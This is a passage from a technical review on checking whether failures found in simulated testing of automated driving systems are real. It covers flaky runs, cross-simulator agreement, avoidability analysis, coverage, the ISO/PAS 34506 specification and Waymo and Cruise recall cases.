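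Some adversaries do transfer to other driving models. Feng and colleagues tested a second model in the same trained traffic without retraining, and still needed only about a thousandth of the usual number of tests. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) reports that efficiency drops when the vehicle under test differs from the stand-in used to prepare the tests, and adapts the traffic to the new vehicle as results come in. With correct weights, a poor match between traffic and vehicle makes the crash-rate estimate converge more slowly but doesn't bias it. But if a generator only looks for collisions and its adversary doesn't suit the new planner, it reports few failures, and the developer can't tell whether the planner is good or the adversary is out of date.

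## Checking that the failures found are real

A search may return hundreds of simulated collisions, and some will not reveal a defect in the ADS. The simulator may have miscalculated, the other driver may have behaved unrealistically, or the collision may have been unavoidable. Developers who treat every collision as a defect waste time and may make the ADS worse, for example by having it brake for dangers that don't exist.

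The quickest check is whether the simulator ran the test that the engineer specified. Suppose a pedestrian is supposed to step out when the ego vehicle is 30 m away, but a trigger fires late and they step out at 18 m. The ADS from the earlier pedestrian example needs 19.25 m to stop, so it hits the pedestrian, although it would have passed the intended test. ISO's final draft of standard 34505 puts this check directly after the test run, followed for virtual tests by an evaluation of the simulation's validity.

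### Repeating the run

Many simulators don't give the same result every time the same software runs in the same concrete scenario. Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025), in *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, suggest several causes. Tasks that run in parallel can finish in a different order, rounding makes a sum depend on the order of its terms, and some programs use the computer's clock instead of simulated time. Many detailed simulators also run on game engines, which may be designed more for fast graphics than for repeatability.

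Near the boundary between a pass and a failure, tiny differences can change the result. In the closing-car example with 1.97 seconds of glare, the ego vehicle stops closing with 0.24 m to spare. If the next camera image arrives 0.05 seconds late, the ego vehicle needs another 0.4 m to stop closing, so the cars collide.

A test is flaky if it passes in some runs and fails in others. In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) measured how common flaky tests are in two simulators, CARLA and BeamNG. They generated 1,000 random tests for each of four set-ups and 100 for a slower one, and ran every test ten times. The table shows the share of tests whose verdict changed between runs.

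| Simulator and driving software | Distance to other vehicles | Worst of all requirements |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA, built-in driver | 6.6% | 16.3% |
| CARLA, Pylot | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| CARLA, Transfuser | 4% | 40% |
| BeamNG, built-in driver | 74.4% | 74.4% |
| BeamNG, lane-keeping only | Not tested | 0.9% |

Osikowicz and colleagues ran each of 128 CARLA scenarios ten times with a single driving system, having ruled out the system's own randomness as a cause of variation. In 40 scenarios (31%), the number of violations varied between runs. At one four-way stop, the ego vehicle got through safely in one run, hit a car in another, blocked the junction in a third, and hit both the car and a motorcycle in a fourth. None of 200 scenarios in MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, varied. They used an old version of CARLA, and CARLA's developers say later releases are more repeatable.

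*Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) discarded the 1% to 5% of tests it observed to be flaky, but Amini and colleagues give good reason to keep such tests. They watched recordings of 40 flaky tests and found only one that broke the laws of physics, because the street had vanished under the car. In others, the ego vehicle hit another vehicle in some runs and narrowly missed it in the rest. Real traffic also varies by centimetres and milliseconds, so a collision that occurs in three runs out of ten may well be a real danger.

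Repetition also finds failures that single runs miss. Random search with Pylot found 19 violations of the minimum distance to other vehicles when it ran each test once, and 66 when it ran each test ten times and kept the worst result. If a scenario fails in a tenth of its runs, one run has a 10% chance of revealing the failure and ten runs have a 65% chance. Ten reruns can also miss a failure, since a scenario that fails in a quarter of its runs would pass all ten about 6% of the time.

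Running every test ten times takes a long time. Osikowicz and colleagues recommend first running at least 30 scenarios ten times each to find out how flaky the set-up is. At five minutes a run, 30 scenarios take 25 hours. Amini and colleagues trained classifiers to predict from a single run which tests need repeating, with F1 scores (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 82% to 96% in three set-ups.

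### Trying another simulator

A failure that recurs every time in one simulator may still be caused by an error in that simulator. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, tested three lane-keeping systems in three simulators. On one 70 m road with three bends, the same system stayed in its lane in one simulator and left it in the other two. When they searched for failures in a single simulator, an average of 47% of the failures also occurred in the others. When the search ran every test in two simulators and favoured those that failed in both, this share rose to 70%. These were driver-assistance systems on empty roads, so the rates may be quite different for an ADS in traffic.

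Agreement between simulators is useful evidence that a failure is real. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) found that two general-purpose simulators together predicted failures in a digital twin (a simulation of a particular physical vehicle) better than either did alone. But two simulators can share a fault. If neither models glare, both will show the closing-car example as safe.

When two simulators give different results, the more realistic one should count for more. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin and colleagues ran 592 scenarios in both a simple and a detailed simulator. The simple ones reported the exact positions of obstacles and used a basic model of vehicle motion. The two results matched in 78.5% of scenarios for Autoware Mini and 62.3% for a motion planner called FrenetiX. Nearly all the matches were passes, with both simulators showing a failure in only 1.7% of scenarios. According to the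 paper's text, the simple simulators missed failures more often than they raised false alarms. The precision and recall figures in its footnote imply the opposite, with fewer than one in ten of the simple simulators' failures recurring in the detailed ones. In either case, a failure found in a simple simulator needs further testing before it is treated as real.

### Comparing the simulation with the track

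Only measurements from real vehicles can show whether a simulator is accurate. Few of the studies that Zhang and colleagues reviewed in 2021 checked their simulators this way, and much of the measured evidence still comes from comparing one simulator with another. Engineers have to check three kinds of model, each against different data.

To check the vehicle model, they send the same braking and steering commands to the real and simulated cars and compare the paths and speeds. Song and colleagues describe a method that accepts a model if its error relative to track tests stays within a set tolerance. The right tolerance depends on the scenario. Suppose the simulated car brakes at 8 m/s² and the real one at only 7 m/s². In the closing-car example, braking then uses up 4.6 m of the gap instead of 4 m, so the error changes the result only if the simulated car had less than about 0.6 m to spare.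 At a closing speed of 30 m/s, the difference is 8 m.

A camera model must reproduce the detection failures that occur with real images, as well as look realistic. To check this, engineers can record a drive into low sun, recreate it in the simulator, run the same detection software on both sets of images, and compare how long it fails to detect the car ahead. If it misses the car for two seconds on the road but only half a second in simulation, the simulator will show the closing-car example as safe.

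Researchers check the traffic model by comparing simulated drivers with recorded ones. Song and colleagues cite work that compares the distances and relative speeds between vehicles, and how and when drivers give way at roundabouts. Matching averages isn't enough, because a model can reproduce the average gap between vehicles and still never produce the short gaps that lead to crashes.

Engineers must also check the complete system, because small errors in separate models can add up. In an open-loop test, they feed recorded sensor data to the ADS and compare its decisions. They then run a closed-loop test, in which the ADS drives and each decision affects what it senses next. On a track, a soft dummy can stand in for the pedestrian. The track tests should include scenarios the ADS passed in simulation as well as those it failed, and engineers have to repeat the tests because no two real runs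 are identical.

### Looking for an escape

A collision that no vehicle could have avoided is weak evidence of a defect, but most tools have not settled whether the collisions they find were avoidable. *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (Zhong, Tang and colleagues, 2021) lists the aims of 32 testing methods. Only one looked specifically for avoidable collisions, and four looked for collisions for which the ego vehicle was responsible. Responsibility is a narrower test because it leaves out avoidable collisions that other drivers cause, which Zhong and colleagues argue an ADS should also escape.

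One way to settle the question is to calculate a reachable set, which contains every state the vehicle could be in at a given moment. Let $R_k$ be the set of positions and speeds that the ego vehicle can reach by time step $k$ without having hit anything. Then

$$R_{k+1} = \{f(x,u) : x \in R_k,\; u \in U\} \setminus O_{k+1},$$

where $f$ calculates the vehicle's motion over one step, $U$ contains every possible combination of braking and steering, and $O_{k+1}$ contains the states in which the vehicle would overlap another road user or leave the road. If the set becomes empty, no manoeuvre could have prevented the collision.

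Take a late cut-in. The ego vehicle is travelling at 16 m/s when a car at 8 m/s appears 3 m ahead, far enough into the lane that the ego vehicle would have to move 1.5 m sideways to clear it. Suppose the tyres allow at most 8 m/s² in any direction and the ADS reacts instantly. Even under full braking, the gap disappears after half a second:

$$8 \times 0.5 - \tfrac{1}{2} \times 8 \times 0.5^2 = 3 \text{ m}.$$

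Under full braking, the vehicle has 0.5 s before contact. In that time, full steering moves it sideways by at most $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 8 \times 0.5^2 = 1$ m, which is half a metre less than it needs to avoid the collision. Braking less only makes the contact happen sooner. The calculation overestimates what the vehicle can do, because it allows full braking and full steering at once, which the tyres can't provide. Since the vehicle can't avoid the collision even under this assumption, the collision is unavoidable.

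The same calculation rules out an escape for any gap below 3.4 m. Between 3.4 and 4 m it is inconclusive, because the oversized set contains positions that a real car might not reach. Above 4 m, braking alone is enough to avoid the collision. An engineer can also search for an evasive manoeuvre by optimising the braking and steering commands. Finding one proves that the collision was avoidable, but the search can miss a manoeuvre that exists.

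Whether a collision is avoidable depends on the reaction time assumed. An ADS that takes half a second to respond needs a gap of more than 8 m to avoid the collision. A driver with the reaction time and braking of the fixed-limit driver model in UN Regulation 157 would need nearly 16 m. At 12 m, the ADS could therefore avoid the collision but the model driver could not, and the developer should record both results.

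Whether a collision counts as avoidable also depends on where the analysis starts. One second before the cut-in, the gap was 11 m. If the other car was already drifting sideways, an ADS that detected the drift and responded within half a second could have matched its speed with 3 m to spare. The analysis should therefore go back to the last moment when the collision could have been avoided and examine what the ADS could have detected by then. Song and colleagues note that unavoidable collisions can still be relevant to testing, although some researchers delete them. In the 3 m case, a vehicle that brakes at once hits the other car at a relative speed of 4 m/s instead of 8 m/s, so the scenario can still test how well the ADS reduces the impact.

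### Checking the other road users

Replayed traffic causes a common kind of false failure. Suppose a recording shows one car following another 10 m behind, both at 14 m/s. In the simulation, the ADS takes the lead car's place and brakes at 8 m/s² for a pedestrian. The follower keeps to its recorded path and speed, and hits the ego vehicle 1.6 seconds later. A driver who braked equally hard after half a second would have stopped 3 m behind it. Zhong and colleagues warn that simulations based on recordings quickly become unrealistic once the ego vehicle leaves its original path.

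A program can run the basic plausibility checks on each failure. It compares accelerations with what a vehicle's tyres or a pedestrian's legs can produce, and speeds and reaction times with recorded behaviour. It can also check whether a driver had a clear view of the hazard and ignored it. Failures involving rare behaviour should be reviewed rather than automatically rejected, since serious crashes often involve such behaviour. Of the 32 methods in the 2021 survey, only one had natural behaviour as a stated aim, and only one had obeying the rules.

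Repairing an implausible scenario is often better than deleting it. If a car crosses a 3.5 m lane in 0.7 seconds, an engineer can slow the lane change to three seconds and run the test again. If the ADS still crashes, the repaired scenario is a much stronger finding. If it doesn't, the engineer can look for the slowest lane change that still causes a crash and judge whether people change lanes that quickly.

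A set of scenarios can be unrealistic as a whole even if every scenario passes these checks. Song and colleagues compared simulated Apollo collisions with real ones and found that the overall mix was unrealistic, although the simulated collisions were similar to the real ones when measured by the distance between individual scenarios. The comparison used only five attributes, none describing how the vehicles moved, so it can't show that the drivers behaved plausibly.

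### Grouping failures by cause

One defect can produce many failures. In the closing-car example at 16 and 8 m/s, varying the gap in steps of 1 m and the glare in steps of 0.1 seconds gives 1,271 scenarios, of which 226 end in a collision. All 226 collisions happen because the ADS holds its speed while it can't see.

Clustering the failures by what happened in each run is a useful start. Sorokin and colleagues used measurements such as the smallest distance, the speed at that moment and the hardest braking. For Autoware Mini with a crossing pedestrian, their method found more than three times as many failures as detailed simulation alone, but the failures were less evenly spread over the clusters. An entropy score, which is 100% for a perfectly even spread, was 43% for their method and 80% for detailed simulation alone, so much of the larger count was repetition. Each cluster needed at least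 three failures, or six for FrenetiX, so a defect that caused only one or two could not form its own cluster.

The events in each of these clusters are similar but may have different causes. To find the cause, engineers change one thing and run the test again. If the collision disappears when the ADS receives the exact position of every object, the fault probably lies in perception. If it remains, they can look at planning and control. Kim and colleagues had to do this kind of tracing by hand to reduce 520 hazardous behaviours to 15 causes, as described earlier.

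Delta debugging automates part of the work by removing elements of a failing test until only those needed for the failure remain. If the test is flaky, meaning that it fails in some runs and passes in others, the method can keep elements that aren't needed. Suppose a collision occurs in 60% of runs, and the program removes an irrelevant parked van. A single rerun has a 40% chance of passing, which would make the van look essential. With five reruns, the chance that all pass is about 1%. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) addresses this problem in systems that include a mobile robot.

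The best test of a grouping is to fix the defect and rerun every failure in the group. If the developer makes the ADS slow down when the camera is blinded and 30 of the 226 scenarios still end in a collision, the fix is incomplete or those 30 have another cause.

### Dangers that the simulator scores as safe

All these checks start from a reported failure, so they can't reveal a scenario that is dangerous in reality but was scored as safe in simulation. This error is worse than a false alarm because nobody looks at the scenario again.

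Sorokin and colleagues took a sample of scenarios that had passed in their simple simulator and reran them in their detailed one. In the pedestrian scenario 20% failed, and for FrenetiX 16% did, although a trained classifier had predicted that the two simulators would agree. In a cut-in scenario, six searches that used only the simple simulator ran about 600 tests each and found no failures that the detailed simulator confirmed. Six searches in the detailed simulator found an average of 129 failures each, in about half as many tests.

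A detailed simulator can also pass scenarios that would fail on the road, and so can a criticality threshold that is too lenient. Retesting a sample of the passes by a more realistic method can catch such false passes. Half the sample might be chosen at random, and half from scenarios that passed narrowly or that depend on a doubtful model, such as a model of glare. If 60 randomly chosen passes all hold up, the share of false passes is below about 5% with 95% confidence, which still allows up to about 5,000 in a set of 100,000.

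### The ISO specification for virtual testing

ISO/PAS 34506:2026, *Qualification of virtual test environments*, gives developers and regulators the first internationally agreed way to judge whether a simulation is trustworthy. ISO published it on 7 October 2026 (ISO, 2026), and Highways News announced it on 5 November in *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*. It is a Publicly Available Specification (PAS), which ISO can issue more quickly than a full international standard.

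The document sets criteria and procedures for assessing a virtual test environment in both open-loop and closed-loop tests. According to Highways News, the assessment covers how well the environment performs, how its makers developed it, and how testers use it. All three matter because a simulator that is accurate and carefully built for dry daylight may still be unsuitable for testing glare. Results from a qualified environment can support an application under UN Regulation 185, which requires manufacturers to show that their test environments are credible. However, the specification doesn't replace the regulation's requirements.

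The ISO specification does not cover the validation of individual models, such as those of sensors or vehicle dynamics, or the evaluation of the ADS itself. A developer with a qualified environment therefore still has to validate the camera model and check each reported failure. The specification's two project leaders led an earlier study that checked a qualification method against track tests in Canada (Anctil, Khastgir and colleagues, *Investigating approaches for qualifying virtual testing platforms for automated vehicle certification*).

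### An order for the checks

It makes sense to run the cheap checks and group the failures by suspected cause before booking a test track, so that each cause needs only a few physical tests.

1. **Compare the run with its specification.** If they differ, correct the test and run it again.
2. **Repeat the run ten times.** If only some runs fail, watch one of them. Discard the result if the simulation itself broke down, and otherwise record how often the failure occurs.
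3. **Check the other road users.** If one behaves implausibly, repair the behaviour and keep the scenario only if the ADS still fails.
4. **Look for an escape.** If there is none, go back to an earlier moment. If there is still none, use the scenario only to test how well the ADS reduces the impact.
5. **Group the remaining failures by cause.** If a fix doesn't remove every failure in a group, split the group and continue the search for causes.
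6. **Reproduce a few failures from each group in a more realistic simulator, then on a track.** If a failure doesn't recur, find the model responsible and correct it. Then rerun the scenarios that passed with the faulty model, because the same error may have hidden real failures among them.

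## Why no single method is enough

Once developers confirm that the failures they found are real, they have to ask what share of the system's weaknesses they have found, and the answer depends on what they count.

### Three kinds of coverage

Zhang and colleagues, who reviewed 86 papers from 2017 to 2020 on finding critical scenarios, distinguish three kinds of coverage. Suppose a developer chooses a scenario space $S$, such as a grid of speeds and gaps, and tests the scenarios $T$ in it. $C$ contains all the critical scenarios in that space, and $F$ contains those that the search has found. $I$ contains all the critical functional insufficiencies of the system in its ODD, with their triggering conditions, and $J$ contains those that the developer has discovered. The three kinds of coverage are

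$$\frac{|T|}{|S|}, \qquad \frac{|F|}{|C|}, \qquad \frac{|J|}{|I|}.$$

They can differ widely within one study, as Zhou's search for Apollo's rear-end crashes shows.

| Coverage of | What it measures | Zhou's search |
|---|---|---|
| The scenario space | Share of the chosen scenarios tested | About 18% |
| The critical scenarios | Share of the dangerous ones found | 97% of the crash scenarios |
| The insufficiencies | Share of the system's weaknesses discovered | Unknown |

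Anyone can calculate the first figure by counting tests. The second requires the true number of crash scenarios, which is available only for a grid small enough to run completely. The third would require a complete list of Apollo's faults. A search on a straight road could not have found one cause of failure that Kim and colleagues identified in Apollo, failed turns at intersections.

Zhang and colleagues consider coverage of the insufficiencies the most important of the three kinds of coverage, because developers look for critical scenarios so they can fix weaknesses. They found that the papers hardly discuss how the three relate, and they found no study in any of the five groups of methods that had validated its coverage against the real world.

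### What a perfect search leaves out

In the previous section's closing-car example, 226 of the 1,271 combinations of gap and glare end in a collision. A developer who runs all 1,271 reaches 100% coverage of both the scenario space and its critical scenarios.

Suppose the car ahead carries a ladder that sticks out 2 m behind its bumper. The ego vehicle then has 2 m less room, and 276 of the same 1,271 combinations end in a collision. The search recorded the additional 50 as safe. A finer grid or a better algorithm would make no difference, because neither adds the ladder to the scenario. If the ADS can't detect the ladder, the ego vehicle may also hit it in good light when pulling up behind the car at a junction. That is a separate functional insufficiency, which the search could not have exposed.

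A method can also include a factor but model it too simply. Zhang and colleagues give the example of another vehicle that always drives at constant speed. If the car ahead does this, with an initial gap of 30 m and 2.5 seconds of glare, the ego vehicle stops gaining on it when they are still 6 m apart. But if the car ahead brakes gently from the start, at 2 m/s², it stops 46 m from where the ego vehicle began. The ego vehicle needs 56 m to stop, so it hits the car.

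A more cautious criticality metric offers some protection. Zhang and colleagues suggest metrics that tolerate errors in the simulation, for instance by flagging a low time to collision as well as an actual collision. A developer who flagged every run with 2 m or less to spare would have flagged all 50 ladder scenarios, even without having considered ladders. But the margin helps only with factors that make a small difference, so it would not have caught the braking car.

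### What data and analysis leave out

Recorded data can contain a hazard that nobody thought of, such as a ladder, but not if the crash form has fields only for speed and road surface. Song, Hu and colleagues, in *Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Driving*, conclude that existing datasets cover common motorway and city conflicts fairly well, but contain too few rural hazards and combinations of bad conditions. Clustering can't recover information missing from the data, and Zhang and colleagues point out that the coverage of clustering depends on whether the analyst chose a complete set of features.

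Data about human traffic may also misrepresent how often an ADS will encounter a scenario, because an ADS can drive differently from a person. For example, an ADS that keeps long gaps will encounter fewer sudden stops at close range and perhaps more cars cutting in.

Expert analysis can be complete only under the assumptions it makes. Zhang and colleagues found four papers that derive pre-crash scenarios by systematically analysing the possible manoeuvres. All four deal with motorways, and their assumptions concern only the road and the other road users. None of the 86 papers explicitly defined the ODD, so readers could not check whether an analysis had covered it.

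Listing consequences instead of causes avoids part of the problem. *A Safety Argument Fragment Towards Safe Deployment of Performant Automated Driving Systems* (Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and Törngren, 2025) bases its safety requirements on categories of loss, such as types of accident, and adds a category for all other losses, which makes the list exhaustive. But nobody can test "other losses" as a scenario, and it doesn't show how often a loss will happen.

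| Kind of danger or information | Knowledge-based methods | Data-driven methods | Search-based methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| A factor missing from every list | Miss it | Can find it, if it occurred and the record shows it | Miss it |
| A rare combination of listed factors | Find it if an analyst asks about it | Find it only if it has occurred | Can find it within the parameter ranges |
| A weakness of one particular ADS | Can infer it from the design | Can find it in that system's logs, rarely in human crash records | Can find it if the simulator reproduces it |
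| A fault added by a new software version | Find it only if someone repeats the analysis | Miss it until the new version runs on the road | Can find it if someone reruns the right scenario |
| Exposure | Expert estimate at best | Can measure it from ordinary driving | Need it as an input |

### Few direct comparisons

An experiment could test this argument by having three teams each apply one family of methods to the same ADS in the same ODD, then counting the insufficiencies that only one team found. Zhang and colleagues describe no such study among their 86 papers. Several clustering studies compared their scenarios with official tests, such as those of the European safety programme Euro NCAP. One study derived a scenario catalogue from collision types and traffic rules, then compared it with recorded driving and official tests. Such comparisons can expose an obvious gap in a set of scenarios,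 but they don't show which weaknesses each set would reveal in a vehicle.

The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association could fit nearly all recorded crashes between vehicles into its grid, but largely because the cells are so broad. The simulated Apollo collisions in *Synthetic vs. Real* differed significantly from reported crashes in California, which suggests that simulation and road driving reveal different kinds of collisions. However, the two sets also came from different vehicles on different roads, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to the method.

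There is therefore very little evidence on how much the three families overlap. The case against relying on only one family is based mainly on logic, as in the ladder example, and on individual failures on the road.

### Failures on the road

Most public information about these failures comes from the companies' own recall reports. The reports describe what happened in some detail but contain little about what the companies had tested beforehand, so any claim about which method would have found a fault earlier is a guess.

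**Waymo and freeway construction.** On 11 and 19 April 2026, Waymo vehicles in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones six times. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its vehicles detect and respond to closures. On 18 May, seven vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the ADS failed to recognise the construction zone, wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The company recalled 3,871 vehicles and had updated the software on all of them by the end of June. It began resuming freeway driving on 25 June.

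An analyst who worked through the six layers of a scenario would probably have listed closed ramps under temporary changes, but might not have combined a closure with a second hazard that made the ADS steer towards the cones. A search could have tried that combination if the simulator contained both. Records of human crashes include crashes at roadworks, but a record of a distracted driver in a closed lane wouldn't help identify a conflict of priorities in software.

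Twelve of the 13 entries happened on two days, since vehicles with the same software can repeat the same mistake at the same place. Calculations that treat dangerous encounters as independent understate how quickly a fleet can repeat one. The measures Waymo took after April did not prevent the May entries, which suggests that dealing with the discovered scenario had not removed the underlying insufficiency.

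**Waymo and school buses.** American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus while its red lights flash and its stop arm is out. Waymo's ADS did so, and it also had a feature to avoid holding up priority vehicles such as buses. According to Waymo's explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the two came into conflict after a software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the ADS predicts other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the ADS sometimes determined that it was holding up the bus and drove on while the stop arm was still out.

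Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September. Field monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September, engineers identified the behaviour in October, and all 3,067 vehicles had the correction by 17 November. No collisions resulted, but Waymo knows of 12 related traffic citations.

Crash data from before the release could not have revealed this fault, because the fault did not yet exist. STPA might have revealed it by identifying that the planner's command to drive on is dangerous while the stop arm is out. Rerunning every school-bus scenario on the new release seems the most direct way to have found it, but that would have worked only if the simulated bus behaved in a way that triggered the wrong prediction.

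Song, Hu and colleagues argue that failures of automated driving emerge only after hundreds of millions of kilometres or more, but the school-bus fault emerged about a week after wide deployment. Some failures are rare because the situations that cause them are rare, while others are common from the day a new version goes on the road.

**Waymo and flooded lanes.** In May 2026, Waymo reported that on faster roads its vehicles might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane they could not cross (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). While a full remedy was still being developed, Waymo tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps (NHTSA, 2026). Whichever method finds such a scenario, someone still has to work out which roads and how much rain to exclude.

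On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 m. In its recall report to NHTSA that November, Cruise said the automated driving system had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, after which it was programmed to pull over. Cruise estimated that a crash with a similar risk could have recurred once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

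At the lower of those frequencies, a fleet has a 90% chance of driving 10 million miles without encountering the problem. Many simulation searches would have missed it because they end the run at the collision, as adaptive stress testing does, and so don't test what the vehicle does afterwards. A team applying guide words to the function "pull over after a crash" might well have asked about a person under the car, though that question is much easier to think of in hindsight.

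These cases are better evidence of the kinds of fault that get through than of what any one method would have missed, since they don't show a single method failing on its own. Waymo, for example, was already using simulation, reconstructed crashes and road driving together. The cases also show that combining methods does not guarantee success.

### The case for relying mainly on one method

Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and Törngren assess 17 methods of providing safety evidence against eight challenges in *Complementary Discussion for Challenge Classification*, a companion to their 2025 review *The Road to Safe Automated Driving Systems*. Their *Collection of research gaps* sorts each method's unsolved problems by how serious they are. The table shows five of the methods.

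| Method | Fundamental challenges | Further obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis and risk assessment | Uncertain surroundings, interaction with others, the ADS's responsibility for all driving decisions, complex functions | Very strict safety targets, adapting to degraded components |
| Field tests | Very strict safety targets, frequent software releases | Interaction with others, responsibility for all driving decisions |
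| Scenario-based testing | Uncertain surroundings, interaction with others, responsibility for all driving decisions | Covering rare scenarios |
| Formal methods | Uncertain surroundings, interaction with others, responsibility for all driving decisions | Complex functions, very strict safety targets, machine learning |
| Data from vehicles in service | None of the eight | Choosing measures that give early warning |

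The entries are the researchers' judgements, not measurements, but they suggest which methods complement each other. Field tests and scenario-based testing share no fundamental challenges, while scenario-based testing and formal methods have the same three.

Data from vehicles in service are the best single source, and there is a strong **case for relying mainly on fleet data**. Real roads contain every factor, including those missing from all lists and simulators. Fleet monitoring identified the first school-bus case, and Waymo's record is good evidence that its vehicles injure fewer people than human drivers do. Researchers are also getting better at making such comparisons fair. The *RAVE Checklist* (2025) gives recommendations for these comparisons from experts in academia, insurance and industry.

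The main objection is that the public is exposed to each danger before it is identified. The thesis *On Statistical Methods for Safety Validation of Automated Vehicles* adds that driving the necessary distance before every release does not scale well. The release with the school-bus fault was in wide use for about two months. At 15 million miles a month, the fleet would have driven about 30 million miles in that time. That distance is enough to compare injury rates, since one would expect about 20 injury crashes at Waymo's average rate and 113 at the human rate. It is too short to compare death rates, because even with no deaths the upper bound would be 10 per 100 million miles, nine times the human rate of 1.09.

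Consecutive versions share most of their software, so miles driven before a new release still have some value as evidence. But the school-bus case shows that a change to one function can create a danger in another, and miles driven before the change can't reveal it. Riedmaier and colleagues describe limiting the exposure by starting on a small set of roads with a safety driver and expanding gradually. They consider this promising for a selected city centre but unsuitable for approving a vehicle meant to drive anywhere.

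**Large-scale simulation** avoids exposing the public to danger. A developer can run millions of dangerous encounters overnight, repeat them for every release, and keep each discovered failure as a permanent test. Gyllenhammar and colleagues write that simulation supports frequent releases and makes large changes to the system efficient to test. It can also cover large urban areas. Riedmaier and colleagues describe a study that simulated hundreds of road users in a 6 km by 3 km area of a Japanese city, over a total of 80,000 km. There were 859 crashes when all driving was manual and 156 with the most automated mix of vehicles.

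Those figures also show that simulated crash rates can be unrealistic. If the 859 crashes happened over a total of 80,000 km, the simulated human drivers crashed once every 93 km. Police in the United States record roughly one crash per 800,000 km. The simulation may still rank the mixes of vehicles correctly, but only a comparison with road data shows that its absolute crash rate can't be right for real traffic.

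Even a far more realistic simulator would leave two further problems. First, the ADS may avoid the situation in which a test begins. If it always slows to 8 m/s beside parked vans, a test in which it is travelling at 14 m/s beside one when a pedestrian steps out is irrelevant, and even many such failures are weak evidence about its safety. Second, test results for machine-learning components don't reliably extend to scenarios between those tested. For example, a detector may pass with the sun at 10 and 12 degrees above the horizon but fail at 11.

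**Formal safety rules** are meant to remove the gaps between tests. Riedmaier and colleagues define testing as checking the safety requirements for a finite set of concrete scenarios, and verification as proving them for the whole scenario space. No number of simulations can establish that the ego vehicle won't hit the car ahead when it brakes, but a proof based on a rule such as the minimum distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety can, as long as both cars stay within the assumed limits. The proof doesn't need a list of reasons why the car ahead might brake, because it holds for all of them.

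A formal proof applies only to a model of the vehicle and the traffic. If glare hides the car ahead from the ADS, the ADS applies its rule for keeping a safe distance as if the road were empty. That rule also doesn't prevent the ego vehicle from driving between two cones into a closed lane. The proof also depends on assumptions that someone has to choose. Gyllenhammar and colleagues warn that worst-case assumptions can make the vehicle perform poorly, while assuming that others obey the rules can make it unsafe. They see formal methods as suitable for a well-defined component or specification. Riedmaier and colleagues recommend combining formal verification with scenarios.

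After the construction-zone and school-bus failures, NHTSA announced that it would identify "behavioral competencies" for automated vehicles and design tests for them. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, wants objective standards so that manufacturers can be certain whether a vehicle complies (Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026)). Fixed tests would set a useful minimum, but Riedmaier and colleagues advise against relying on a small set of standard scenarios, because developers would optimise for them and the results might no longer reflect how the vehicle drives in other scenarios.

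### When combined methods share a blind spot

Several methods together may be little better than one if they all miss the same dangers. Suppose three methods each miss 10% of dangers. If their misses are independent, all three miss only 0.1³, or 1 danger in 1,000. But if half of each method's misses come from a vocabulary that all three share, together they miss at least 5%, or 50 in 1,000. Combining them is still worthwhile, because each method alone misses 100 in 1,000. But a developer who assumed independence would underestimate the share of dangers missed by a factor of at least 50.

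A team can easily use all three families of methods and still miss a critical scenario. For example, it might take its categories from a crash database, build an ontology from them, turn the ontology into parameters and search those parameters in a simulator. If the database has no field for low sun, every stage will omit glare, and the agreement between the stages will look like confirmation. Similarly, two teams with different search algorithms will both miss a wet-road skid if the road in their simulator is always dry.

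Research on critical scenarios seems to have had a gap of this kind. Zhang and colleagues counted how many of the studies they reviewed considered factors from each layer of a scenario:

| Layer | Studies |
|---|---|
| Conditions inside the ego vehicle | 3 |
| Road | 36 |
| Traffic infrastructure | 7 |
| Temporary changes, such as roadworks | 0 |
| Road users and other objects | 81 |
| Weather and light | 30 |
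| Digital information | 0 |

The count is probably too low in places. It shows no perception studies for any layer, although the review describes several that add rain or change the brightness in camera images. Still, none of the studies appears to have varied roadworks, whether they used analysis, data mining or search.

Roadworks have since featured in several prominent failures. Besides Waymo's, Song, Hu and colleagues list two from 2025 in China. A Xiaomi car with driver assistance hit work-zone barriers on a motorway in a fatal crash, and a Baidu robotaxi in Chongqing drove through temporary barriers into a construction pit. They attribute the Baidu crash partly to a mismatch between the map, what the vehicle perceived and the actual closure. The gap in the literature shows that three families of methods can leave the same layer uncovered for years, though it doesn't prove that the companies'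 own testing had the same gap.

The remedy is to combine methods that rest on different assumptions. Zhang and colleagues recommend analysing the system in both directions, from vehicle-level safety goals down to causes and from component errors up to their effects, because one analysis may reveal what the other omits. Someone should also review the cases that don't fit the categories. The few scenes that the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association could not fit into its grid are the most likely to contain a behaviour that the existing categories miss.

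At least one method should work without the list of parameters that the other methods share. Shadow mode is a good candidate because it compares the driver's actions with those the ADS would have taken. If a driver brakes for a ladder and the ADS would not have, shadow mode can detect the disagreement even if the list doesn't include ladders. Similarly, when other methods share a simulator, track tests can reveal problems that it doesn't model, such as sun glare blinding a camera.

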